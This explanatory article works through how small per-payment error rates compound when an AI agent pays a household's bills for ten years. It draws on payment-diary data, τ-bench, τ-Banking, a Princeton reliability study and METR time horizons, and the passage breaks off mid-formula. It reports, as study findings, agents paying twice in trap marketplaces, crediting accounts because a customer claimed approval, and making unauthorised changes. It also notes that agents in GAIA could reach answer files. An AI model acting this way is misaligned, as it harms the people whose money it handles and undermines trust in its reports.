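# How small error rates add up when an AI agent makes payments for ten years

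## The arithmetic of 3,000 payments

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks in other software by opening pages, reading documents, and filling in and submitting forms. One obvious use is paying a household's bills. The agent watches for invoices, works out what the household owes and to whom, and sends the money, usually without anyone checking each payment. Each payment is simple, but a household makes thousands of them in a decade, so an error rate that looks negligible over a hundred test tasks can still produce dozens of wrong payments. How reliable the agent should be depends partly on how many payments it will make and partly on which errors the household can tolerate.

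### A household and its agent

If an agent for a household of two adults makes 300 payments a year, it makes 3,000 in ten years. At ten steps per payment, where a step is a single action, that is 30,000 steps. The steps for an electricity bill might be to notice that the bill has arrived, read the amount, read the due date, check that nobody has already paid it, choose the payee, look up the payee's account number, enter the amount, set the date, submit the payment, and record what happened. Ten is a round number; a charge to a saved card could take fewer steps and a confusing medical bill many more.

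The Federal Reserve's Diary of Consumer Payment Choice is a good check on whether 300 payments a year is realistic, because it asks a representative sample of Americans to record every payment they make over three days in October. *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026) reports an average of 47 payments a month per person in 2025, 30 of them in person and 17 remote (online, by phone or by post). That comes to 564 a year for one adult, far more than the 300 assumed for two. But most of these payments are for things like groceries, petrol and coffee bought at a till, where a software agent has little to do.

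In October 2024, the average person paid 10.2 bills and made 38.0 purchases, according to the Atlanta Fed's *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice Tables* (2025). The average bill was $418 and the average purchase $68, so bills made up a fifth of payments by number and 60% by value (Foster, Greene and Stavins, *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, 2025). People paid 8.9 of those bills remotely and made the same number of purchases remotely.

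Two average adults therefore pay about 214 remote bills a year and make about as many remote purchases. An agent that makes 300 payments a year would cover all of the household's remote bills and roughly two in five of its remote purchases. Doubling the figures for one adult gives only a rough estimate because the Diary counts people, not households, and a couple who share one electricity bill probably pay fewer than twice as many bills as one average adult. O'Brien and Phelps also report that people in the poorest households make 31 payments a month, while those in the richest make 58.

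Two variants cover most of that range. At 200 payments a year, the agent makes all of one average adult's remote payments. At 1,000 a year, it makes nearly all of two adults' payments, including those in shops.

### What counts as an error

An agent can get a payment wrong in five ways: it can pay the wrong payee, pay the wrong amount, pay twice, pay late, or never pay. The per-payment error rate, p, is the share of payments that go wrong in any of these ways, including errors that are later corrected, such as a duplicate that the electricity company refunds. The agent's log doesn't show missed payments, so anyone measuring p has to start from a list of the payments that fell due rather than those the agent sent.

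Current agents make some of these errors much more often than others. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), agents bought things in a marketplace where some sellers set traps for them, and 175 of 960 payment runs failed. Agents paid twice in 55 of the failed runs and paid more than the listed price in another 55. Nearly all the failures came from weaker models; the best three each failed one task out of 80. Electricity companies don't usually set traps, so a household shouldn't expect the same mix of errors.

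Duplicate payments can occur even when sellers are honest, because sometimes an agent submits a payment and the confirmation never arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the payment failed or only the receipt was lost, so a retry may pay twice. Ordinary payment software sends the same identifying key with every retry so that the receiver can discard the copy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model writes its request afresh each time, so the key may no longer match. The paper cites UndoBench, a test that deliberately loses the confirmation, in which simple retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Lost confirmations are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, but some will occur over 3,000 payments.

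### Inside a payment, steps multiply

If a payment takes m steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability s independently of the others, then the payment is right with probability s^m. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 0.99^10, or 90.4%, of ten-step payments correctly, so it gets nearly one in ten wrong. At 99.9% per step, 99.0% of these payments succeed. When the error rate per step is small, the error rate for a ten-step payment is about ten times as high.

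*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this formula on nine models and four kinds of synthetic task, varying the number of steps. A curve of the form s^m fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The models were mostly old or small, so their success rates are a poor guide to an agent that someone would trust with money today, but the shape of the curve is still useful. The formula requires accuracy per step to stay constant, but on average it fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

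That drop could have two explanations, which Mittal's average does not separate. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far, may rise as a run goes on. Or agents that have already made a mistake may keep making them, which lowers the average without making a first mistake more likely.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) has a cleaner comparison. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of those. The paper's explanation is that agents persist in an error once they have made it. This seems incomplete, because the formula already counts the whole run as failed at the first failure, so persisting afterwards can't lower the success rate further. First failures must also have become more likely in the longer tasks. The same data provide some evidence of this,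 as the early-failure rate of another model, DeepSeek V3, rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones.

Recovery lowers the failure rate. If an agent enters the wrong amount but corrects it before submitting, the step was faulty but the payment is correct. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much this can matter with a made-up model. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% do.

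So s^m is a baseline. The household can mostly avoid relying on it, because everything that follows uses only p, which it can estimate by counting whole payments. The step figures convert p into a rough measure of how reliable each action has to be if nothing gets repaired along the way.

### Across payments, errors accumulate

A wrong step makes the whole payment wrong, but a wrong payment doesn't affect the other 2,999. The main concern across payments is therefore how many go wrong. The expected number is N × p, where N is the number of payments and p is the chance that any one of them goes wrong. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. The formula for the chance of no errors, (1 − p)^N, requires independence.

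| Success per payment | Success per step (ten steps) | 200 a year: expected errors; chance of none | 300 a year: expected errors; chance of none | 1,000 a year: expected errors; chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.90% | 20; practically 0 | 30; practically 0 | 100; practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 2; 14% | 3; 5% | 10; 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.2; 82% | 0.3; 74% | 1; 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9999% | 0.02; 98% | 0.03; 97% | 0.1; 90% |

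An agent that pays 99% of bills correctly makes a wrong payment every four months on average. At 99.9%, a household should expect an average of three errors over the decade, though about one household in twenty would see none and about one in twelve would see six or more.

For a household to have a 90% chance of a decade without a single error, (1 − p)^3,000 must equal 0.9. This requires a success rate of 99.9965% per payment, or one error in about 28,500 payments. The required rate per step is 99.99965%. With 200 payments a year, the required success rate per payment falls slightly to 99.9947%, and with 1,000 it rises to 99.9989%.

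Figures like these are very hard to verify. The three best models in *Agent Money Benchmark* each completed 79 of 80 tasks and made no money errors. But an agent that gets 3.7% of its payments wrong still has a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in 80 payments, and it would make about 110 errors over 3,000. A test this small can expose a bad agent, but it can't show that a good one is reliable enough. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 consecutive correct payments, as many as the household makes in ten years. For the 99.9965% target, it takes about 85,000.

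"No error in ten years" is only one possible standard, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer it. A household might not mind three duplicate payments that the payees refund, but be badly hurt by one missed insurance premium. The money lost per error or the rate at which people make the same mistakes themselves would also be reasonable standards. The 90% is arbitrary too. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of ten years without an error needs 99.977% accuracy per payment, which allows between six and seven times as many errors.

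### The same average, spread differently

The table is calculated as if all households were alike and errors were unrelated. Both assumptions are probably wrong, and the average error rate alone isn't enough to work out how far off the table is.

If 90% of households have an error rate of 0.01% and the other 10% have a rate of 0.91%, the average is 0.1%, as in the table's 99.9% row. A company could truthfully advertise 99.9% reliability, even though hardly any of its customers would experience that rate. About 67% of households would get through ten years without an error, compared with 5% in the table. The households with the higher rate would average 27 errors each and account for 91% of all errors.

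The numbers in that example are invented, but differences like these are plausible. One household might get electronic invoices from five large companies, while another has a landlord who changes banks, a clinic that sends paper bills, and two family members with the same initials. An agent's performance can vary widely by type of task. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed all of the budgeting tasks but only 26.9% of the adversarial ones. Identical households can also get different results by chance. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes simulated businesses in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered.

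Some mistakes recur with each later payment until somebody finds them. If the agent saves a wrong account number for the water company in March, it will have sent four monthly payments to a stranger by June. The effect on the totals depends on what p measures. If p is the share of all payments that go wrong, repeats included, then 0.1% still means three wrong payments on average. But if each mistake spoils four payments, those three come from an average of only 0.75 separate mistakes, so the errors fall on fewer households and the chance of ten years without a wrong payment rises from 5% to 47%. A test that starts every task with a blank memory counts only new mistakes. If such a test gives 0.1%, the household should expect three mistakes and twelve wrong payments.

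How long a mistake goes uncorrected therefore matters about as much as how often mistakes occur. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek V3's rising early-failure rate, though both may be true of different tasks. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. For the household, such evidence might be an unread reminder from the water company in the inbox that the agent manages.

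A common-cause failure produces many errors across households from one source, such as a faulty model update that reaches every user at once. If an update makes each household's agent pay one bill twice, and the agents make no other errors in the decade, the error rate is one in 3,000 payments, or 0.033%. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 37% of households would have none. With the update, every household has one, and all the duplicate payments occur within the same few days, affecting the same banks and customer-service lines.

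The same error can also occur without an update, and in models from different companies. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, had four models from competing developers (Gemini, Grok, Opus and Sol) settle a merchant's returned goods, with eight attempts each. In 27 of the 32 attempts, the agent subtracted the processing fees when it calculated the customer's credit and then charged them again as a separate item. In 23 of them, the customer ended up short by the same amount, $344.20. A customer who found the mistake and switched to another of these models would probably have met it again.

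## τ-bench and the Princeton study: testing whether agents succeed every time

Most benchmarks run an agent once on each task and report the share of tasks it completed. A household also wants to know whether an agent that paid the gas bill correctly in January will do so again in February, and in the 118 months after that. In June 2024 Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench, which tests this kind of consistency by having agents repeat the same tasks. τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task.

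### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on customer service for an online shop or an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent has to work out the two amounts, tell her, and return only the bottle.

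When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent passes only if everything matches. Its other wording and the order in which it looks things up don't affect the score, so no person has to judge them. But the program can't detect a bad process that leads to the right result. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass. Similarly, a household that checked only the amount paid wouldn't notice if its agent paid the plumber before anyone had agreed that the leak was fixed.

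τ-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each new attempt at a task uses the same database and the same instructions for the customer, but the customer words her messages differently, which can change how the conversation goes.

### Estimating pass^k

An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. A household can't make several rent payments and keep only the correct one, so pass^k is more useful for payments.

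Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Let C(n,k) be the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. Of these, C(c,k) contain only successes, so the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k).

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, any given set of k attempts has probability p^k of containing only successes. The share of sets with only successes therefore averages p^k, so the estimate is unbiased. Raising the observed success rate to the power k would overestimate p^k on average. With six successes in eight attempts, for example, the formula gives a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%, while 0.75^4 is 32%. The benchmark's overall pass^k is the average of these estimates across all tasks.

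### Some tasks fail again and again

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024. On a single attempt, it completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and only 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. Current models do much better, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between 61% and 25% still shows how far a success rate can fall when an agent has to succeed every time.

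If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed at every shop task, and its attempts were independent, its pass^8 would have been 0.612^8, or about 2%. The actual figure was 25%, about twelve times as high, so the agent was much more consistent than the fall from its pass^1 of 61% might suggest. It succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and failed often on others. For example, if it always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and succeeded 48% of the time on the rest, its pass^1 would be 61% and its pass^8 would be 25%, though many other mixtures fit equally well. Yao and colleagues also ran each shop task at least 40 times with another model, GPT-4 Turbo, and its success rates varied widely from task to task.

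The τ-bench researchers then examined GPT-4o's failures by hand. In 55% of the failures that were the agent's fault, it entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information, often after choosing the right tool. In another 19%, it did only part of what the customer wanted. One customer asked the agent to correct a wrong address in all her orders, but it stopped after checking one. An agent that pays bills could likewise enter the wrong amount or overlook the second of two invoices.

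This clustering need not change the number of errors a household should expect. The 300 payments a year equal one payment a month to each of 25 payees, or 120 payments per payee over the decade. If the agent gets 0.1% of payments to every payee wrong, the household should expect three errors. It should also expect three if the agent never fails with 24 of the payees but gets 2.5% of its payments to the last one wrong, perhaps because that payee is a clinic that sends confusing bills. The chance of a decade without errors is about 5% in both cases.

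Clustering within a household therefore doesn't change the total number of errors, but it makes them easier to prevent. Someone who checks only the clinic's bills will catch every error by looking at 12 payments a year instead of 300. But the household first has to find out which payee needs checking. If the agent failed half the time with the clinic, the household would probably notice within a couple of months. At a 2.5% failure rate, there is a 74% chance of getting through the first year without an error.

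Monthly bills also differ from repeated attempts at a benchmark task. In τ-bench, every attempt starts with the same database and no memory of earlier attempts. An agent that pays bills can save a payee's details and reuse them, which should help it make later payments more consistently, though it would also repeat any error in those details. The bills also change as companies alter their prices and invoice layouts.

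### τ-Banking and the newest models

As models improved, Sierra added harder tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced τ-Banking, in which the agent handles customer support for a fictional bank. The bank's policies and procedures are spread over 698 documents, and the agent has to find the ones that apply. Some of its tools appear only in those documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page won't know that it can, say, close an account. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33 calls.

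The order of the calls can matter too. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and then to raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order she made them.

When Sierra released τ-Banking in March 2026, the best pass^1 was 25.5%. The table gives some of the results from Shi and colleagues.

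| Model and how it got the documents | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, searching files with typed commands | 25.5% | 16.8% | 11.9% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, searching by meaning | 24.7% | 17.0% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, searching files with typed commands | 20.6% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the right documents supplied | 39.7% | 31.6% | 28.4% | 26.8% |

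These results show the same clustering as GPT-4o's. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, GPT-5.2 in the second row would have a pass^4 of 0.4%, not 13.4%. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the chance that the agent succeeds again on a task where it has succeeded every time so far. For the same GPT-5.2 results, that chance is 69% after one success, 85% after two and 93% after three. A few correct payments to the same company are therefore evidence that the agent can handle that company. But even at 93%, the next attempt has a one-in-fourteen chance of failing, and a household can't tell from three good months whether the true rate is 93% or 99.9%.

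Scores have since risen considerably. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from some months after the release, reports a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6% for GPT-5.5. Sierra says pass^4 has more than doubled from 9.3%, the score of the GPT-5.2 set-up that had the best pass^1. GPT-5.5's pass^4 is about 50% higher than the best at release, which was 13.4%. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the set-up, because Sierra let the newer models choose among several search methods and reason for as long as they could.

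By the start of December 2026, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which reports the company's own runs of the same tasks, was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable with Sierra's. If the ratio of pass^4 to pass^1 is the same for Qwen3.8 Max as it was for GPT-5.5, Qwen3.8 Max would succeed four times out of four on about 28% of the tasks.

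### Why routine bills are easier

The best agents would almost certainly get fewer than half of a household's bills wrong, even though they fail about half of τ-Banking tasks, which take about as many tool calls as a ten-step payment takes steps. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, where the tasks were purchases, the best three models each failed only one task in 80.

Shi and colleagues made the τ-Banking tasks hard on purpose, with rules that steer the simulated customer towards awkward cases. A customer may ask for something that the bank's policy forbids, or wait until the agent has frozen all three of her debit cards before mentioning that she has found one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60% of the time even when it had the right documents from the start, so finding them isn't the only difficulty. Paying an electricity bill, by contrast, seldom requires an agent to reconcile several policies, and after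 the first few months the agent will have done it before.

Benchmark designers also have a reason to avoid easy tasks, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Sierra reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt at the older shop, airline and telecom tasks. Most of a household's payments are the easy kind that a designer would leave out.

Some of the failures would carry over to household payments, though. In about 23% of the failed τ-Banking runs, the agent searched inefficiently or made an assumption when the customer's request was vague. One customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed she meant credit cards. A household that says "pay the phone bill" when it has two phone contracts could get a similar result. In about 4%, the agent believed the customer without checking. Many agents credited a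 customer's account because she said the bank had approved her disputes, although the system showed one still under review. An agent that reads a household's email will eventually receive a message saying that the landlord has a new bank account, and it could believe that without checking too.

A few hard cases can also produce most of the errors. Suppose one payment in a hundred is as hard as a τ-Banking task, such as a medical bill that an insurer has partly paid. That is 30 payments over ten years. If the agent gets half of them wrong, it makes 15 errors, five times as many as the household would expect at 99.9% reliability, even if it handles the other 2,970 payments perfectly. So τ-Banking scores may be a good guide to where an agent's errors over a decade will come from, even though they are little help in predicting how it will do on an ordinary month's bills.

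### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, six Princeton University researchers (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure more than repeated success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used 26 of the τ-bench airline tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps.

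Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and the order of fields in a database. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Another language model checked the records of the runs for rule violations.

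They used all this to calculate twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when the wording or conditions change. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its success. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The Princeton study's main finding is that newer models are much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score rose moderately over time on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

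This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two scales differ. The reliability score is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness (the researchers report safety separately, so that a good average can't hide rare disasters). Every agent already scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the average had little room to rise. And a rise in reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 isn't necessarily a smaller improvement for users than a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80%.

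#### Consistency and its corrected formula

The researchers calculate outcome consistency, one of the twelve measures, as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of an agent's five attempts at a task that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

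The first version of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency. Its variance formula divided by one less than the number of attempts, which for pass-or-fail results made the variance larger than the maximum whenever the attempts disagreed. The score then came out negative and the program set it to zero, so four successes out of five scored the same as a near-even split. Four readers noticed the problem, and Princeton corrected it in the final version. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the earlier draft, gives outcome consistency as 30% to 75%, which is too low because of this error. The corrected scores, for a set of models that includes newer ones, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

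Even the corrected score is slightly too high. With only five attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time won't always split its results as evenly as possible, so its average score is 0.2 rather than 0.

For a household, a bigger limitation is that the measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. An agent that never pays the water bill is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The researchers designed the measure this way to separate reliability from accuracy, which helps when comparing two equally accurate agents. An agent that always fails with the same two payees is much easier for a household to manage than one whose failures are spread randomly across all 25. But pass^k counts only successes, so it is the better measure of whether the bills get paid.

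#### Knowing when to ask

An agent doesn't have to be right every time if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong and ask someone. The researchers measured this ability by checking whether an agent had been more confident in a successful attempt than in a failed one. An agent that is always more confident in its successes scores 1, and one whose confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeds scores 0.5. On the Princeton tracker, scores range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying its failures.

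Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate. An agent that reports 80% confidence is now more likely to be right about 80% of the time. That doesn't help much if it reports 80% for every task, because the number doesn't distinguish the tasks it will get right from the ones it will get wrong.

A household could check the 5% of payments in which the agent has the least confidence. As a rough estimate, a score of 0.75 means this would catch about a quarter of the errors, assuming the agent's confidence in its successes and its confidence in its failures follow bell curves with the same spread. Over ten years, the household would review 150 payments and find, on average, fewer than one of the three errors expected at 99.9% reliability. With a score of 0.54, it would find about 7% of the errors, barely more than the 5% it would find by checking payments at random.

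#### Rewording, and wrong amounts

Most agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but they had more trouble when the instructions were reworded. On the tracker, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy after rewording. Random variation alone would lower this score somewhat because it is capped at 1, but the score for tool failures has the same cap, and eight of the 15 agents reached 1.00 on it. Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest models handled rewording modestly better.

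Rewording matters less to someone who gives an agent one standing instruction than to someone who types a new request each time. But it would matter to a couple if one says "cancel my subscription" and the other says "end my plan". The effect of rewording may also be a reason to keep using an instruction that works.

The researchers used the airline tasks to count four kinds of rule violation: making unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify the customer's identity, and letting customers talk the agent out of a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for all models. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall, and serious violations were rare. Still, a wrong amount is also one of the five ways to get a payment wrong, and *Bank-World* found that four newer models made the same kind of mistake with a merchant's fees.

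#### How far to trust the results

The airline half of the study has only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. Repeating each task five times helps less than it seems to, because an agent often gets the same result each time. If every task either always succeeded or always failed, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about eight points, so many of the differences between leading models could be due to chance. GAIA has more tasks, but while preparing the final version, the Princeton team discovered that agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working directory and on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked both routes and reran the tests.

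Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. They built only one kind of agent for each benchmark, and a different design around the same model might be more reliable. For example, a payment company could let the model choose the bill and have ordinary software make the transfer. Most of the safety results depend on the judgement of a language model, which can be wrong. Where they could, the researchers also used settings that minimise randomness, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice.

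A more basic objection is that reliability doesn't need its own measures, because an agent that is accurate enough is automatically reliable. The paper replies that this is true only near perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. This is a good answer for an agent that is right 80% of the time. But a household should let an agent pay its bills only if the agent is close to perfect, and for such agents the objection is mostly right. An agent with an average accuracy of 99.9% has an outcome consistency of at least 0.996, however its failures are distributed, so the measure barely distinguishes such agents from one another. The severity of the remaining errors, and whether the agent can flag them, would still matter.

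In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. That range includes the 99.9965% that would give a household a 90% chance of an error-free decade. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that range. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. An agent that is right 99% of the time needs one such reduction to reach 99.9%, and almost one and a half more to reach 99.9965%.

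### What a clean test can show

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper bound on its error rate is the rate p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, for example, the error rate is probably below 1%.

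If some trials fail, the bound is higher, and the test has to be longer to show the same thing.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Trials needed to show 0.1% | Trials needed to show 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3,000 | 85,600 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,700 | 135,500 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,300 | 179,900 |

An agent that only just meets the standard, with a true error rate of exactly 0.0035%, has a 5% chance of passing such a test by completing 85,600 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about 0.00012%, which is 28 times lower than the standard requires.

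Writing the tasks is much harder than paying for the trials, because people have to work out the correct result of each task and two reviewers then check it. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 cost $2.15 per τ-Banking task when it searched files with typed commands, so 85,600 trials would cost about $184,000, which a bank could easily afford.

Repeating a small set of tasks is no substitute for testing many different ones. Failures cluster in particular tasks, so a hundred attempts at one task show very little about the others. Even if an agent passed all 97 τ-Banking tasks on every repetition, the upper bound on the share of similar tasks that it always fails would still be about 3%. At that bound, a household with 25 payees would have a roughly even chance of including at least one that the agent can never pay correctly.

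Real payments would provide more variety. A company with 1,000 households like the one in this example would make 300,000 payments a year and reach 85,600 in about three and a half months. But the company would have to find every error, including payments the agent failed to make, and leave the agent unchanged, since a new version of the model could have a different error rate. The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, and a faulty update that affects everyone at once breaks that assumption.

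### When the answer key is wrong

These calculations assume that the test marks every result correctly, but a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only 26. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the reduced set, some expected answers contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy said it couldn't cancel, or to make changes on dates that had already passed. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* has since added corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks, many of them from outside audits by Amazon and others.

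A wrong answer key makes a good agent fail the same task every time, which looks the same as the clustering described above. Some tasks that agents always fail may be impossible to pass. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because some of the answers they had been confident in were correct but marked wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, though, so bad answer keys don't explain most of the variation between repeated attempts.

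Mistakes in the marking can also make an agent look better than it is. Yao and colleagues refined their tasks by watching GPT-4 Turbo attempt them, and they say this may have introduced some bias. If test writers rely on a model to draft the answers, and the agent makes the same mistake as the model, the mistake counts as a success.

The simulated customer can also be at fault. Shi and colleagues had annotators read 194 τ-Banking conversations, and in four of them, or 2%, the customer made an error that could have prevented even a perfect agent from succeeding. In the original shop tasks, four of GPT-4o's 40 failures in one round of 115 attempts came from mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which Yao and colleagues then fixed. Error rates like these are tolerable when the agents being tested fail a third of the time, but to confirm that an agent's error rate is 0.0035%,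 a test would need fewer than one marking error in 28,500 tasks. A single marking error in the 115 shop tasks would give a flawless agent a measured error rate of 0.9%, about 250 times the 0.0035% the test is meant to confirm.

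## METR's time horizons: how success falls as tasks get longer

Leading AI agents now complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day. Paying an electricity bill takes a person only a few minutes, but how often such an agent would get one wrong depends on how quickly the failure rate drops as tasks get shorter. The best data on this come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but curves that fit the data similarly well imply very different failure rates for short tasks. For an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks, and a household whose bills would each take a person three minutes, the three curves below imply 9, 77 and 120 wrong payments in ten years.

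### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, where length means the time a skilled person needs. It measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

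In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That March, its time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, were 11 hours 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and just over an hour at 80%. The 50% figure is very uncertain because the set has so few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

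The tasks soon became too easy for newer models. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

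The March figures for Opus 4.6 therefore no longer describe the best models, but they still show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Raising the required rate from 50% to 80% cut the horizon from 12 hours to about one hour, and a household needs a success rate of at least 99.9%.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks or small changes in method could shift the result a lot.

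METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems don't depend on each other. In the same way, a decade of 3,000 payments counts as a three-minute task done 3,000 times rather than one long task. A longer time horizon helps the household only if the agent also fails less often on short tasks.

### Three curves for the same data

The simplest curve assumes a constant hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. This is the s^m formula again, with minutes in place of steps. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

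S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

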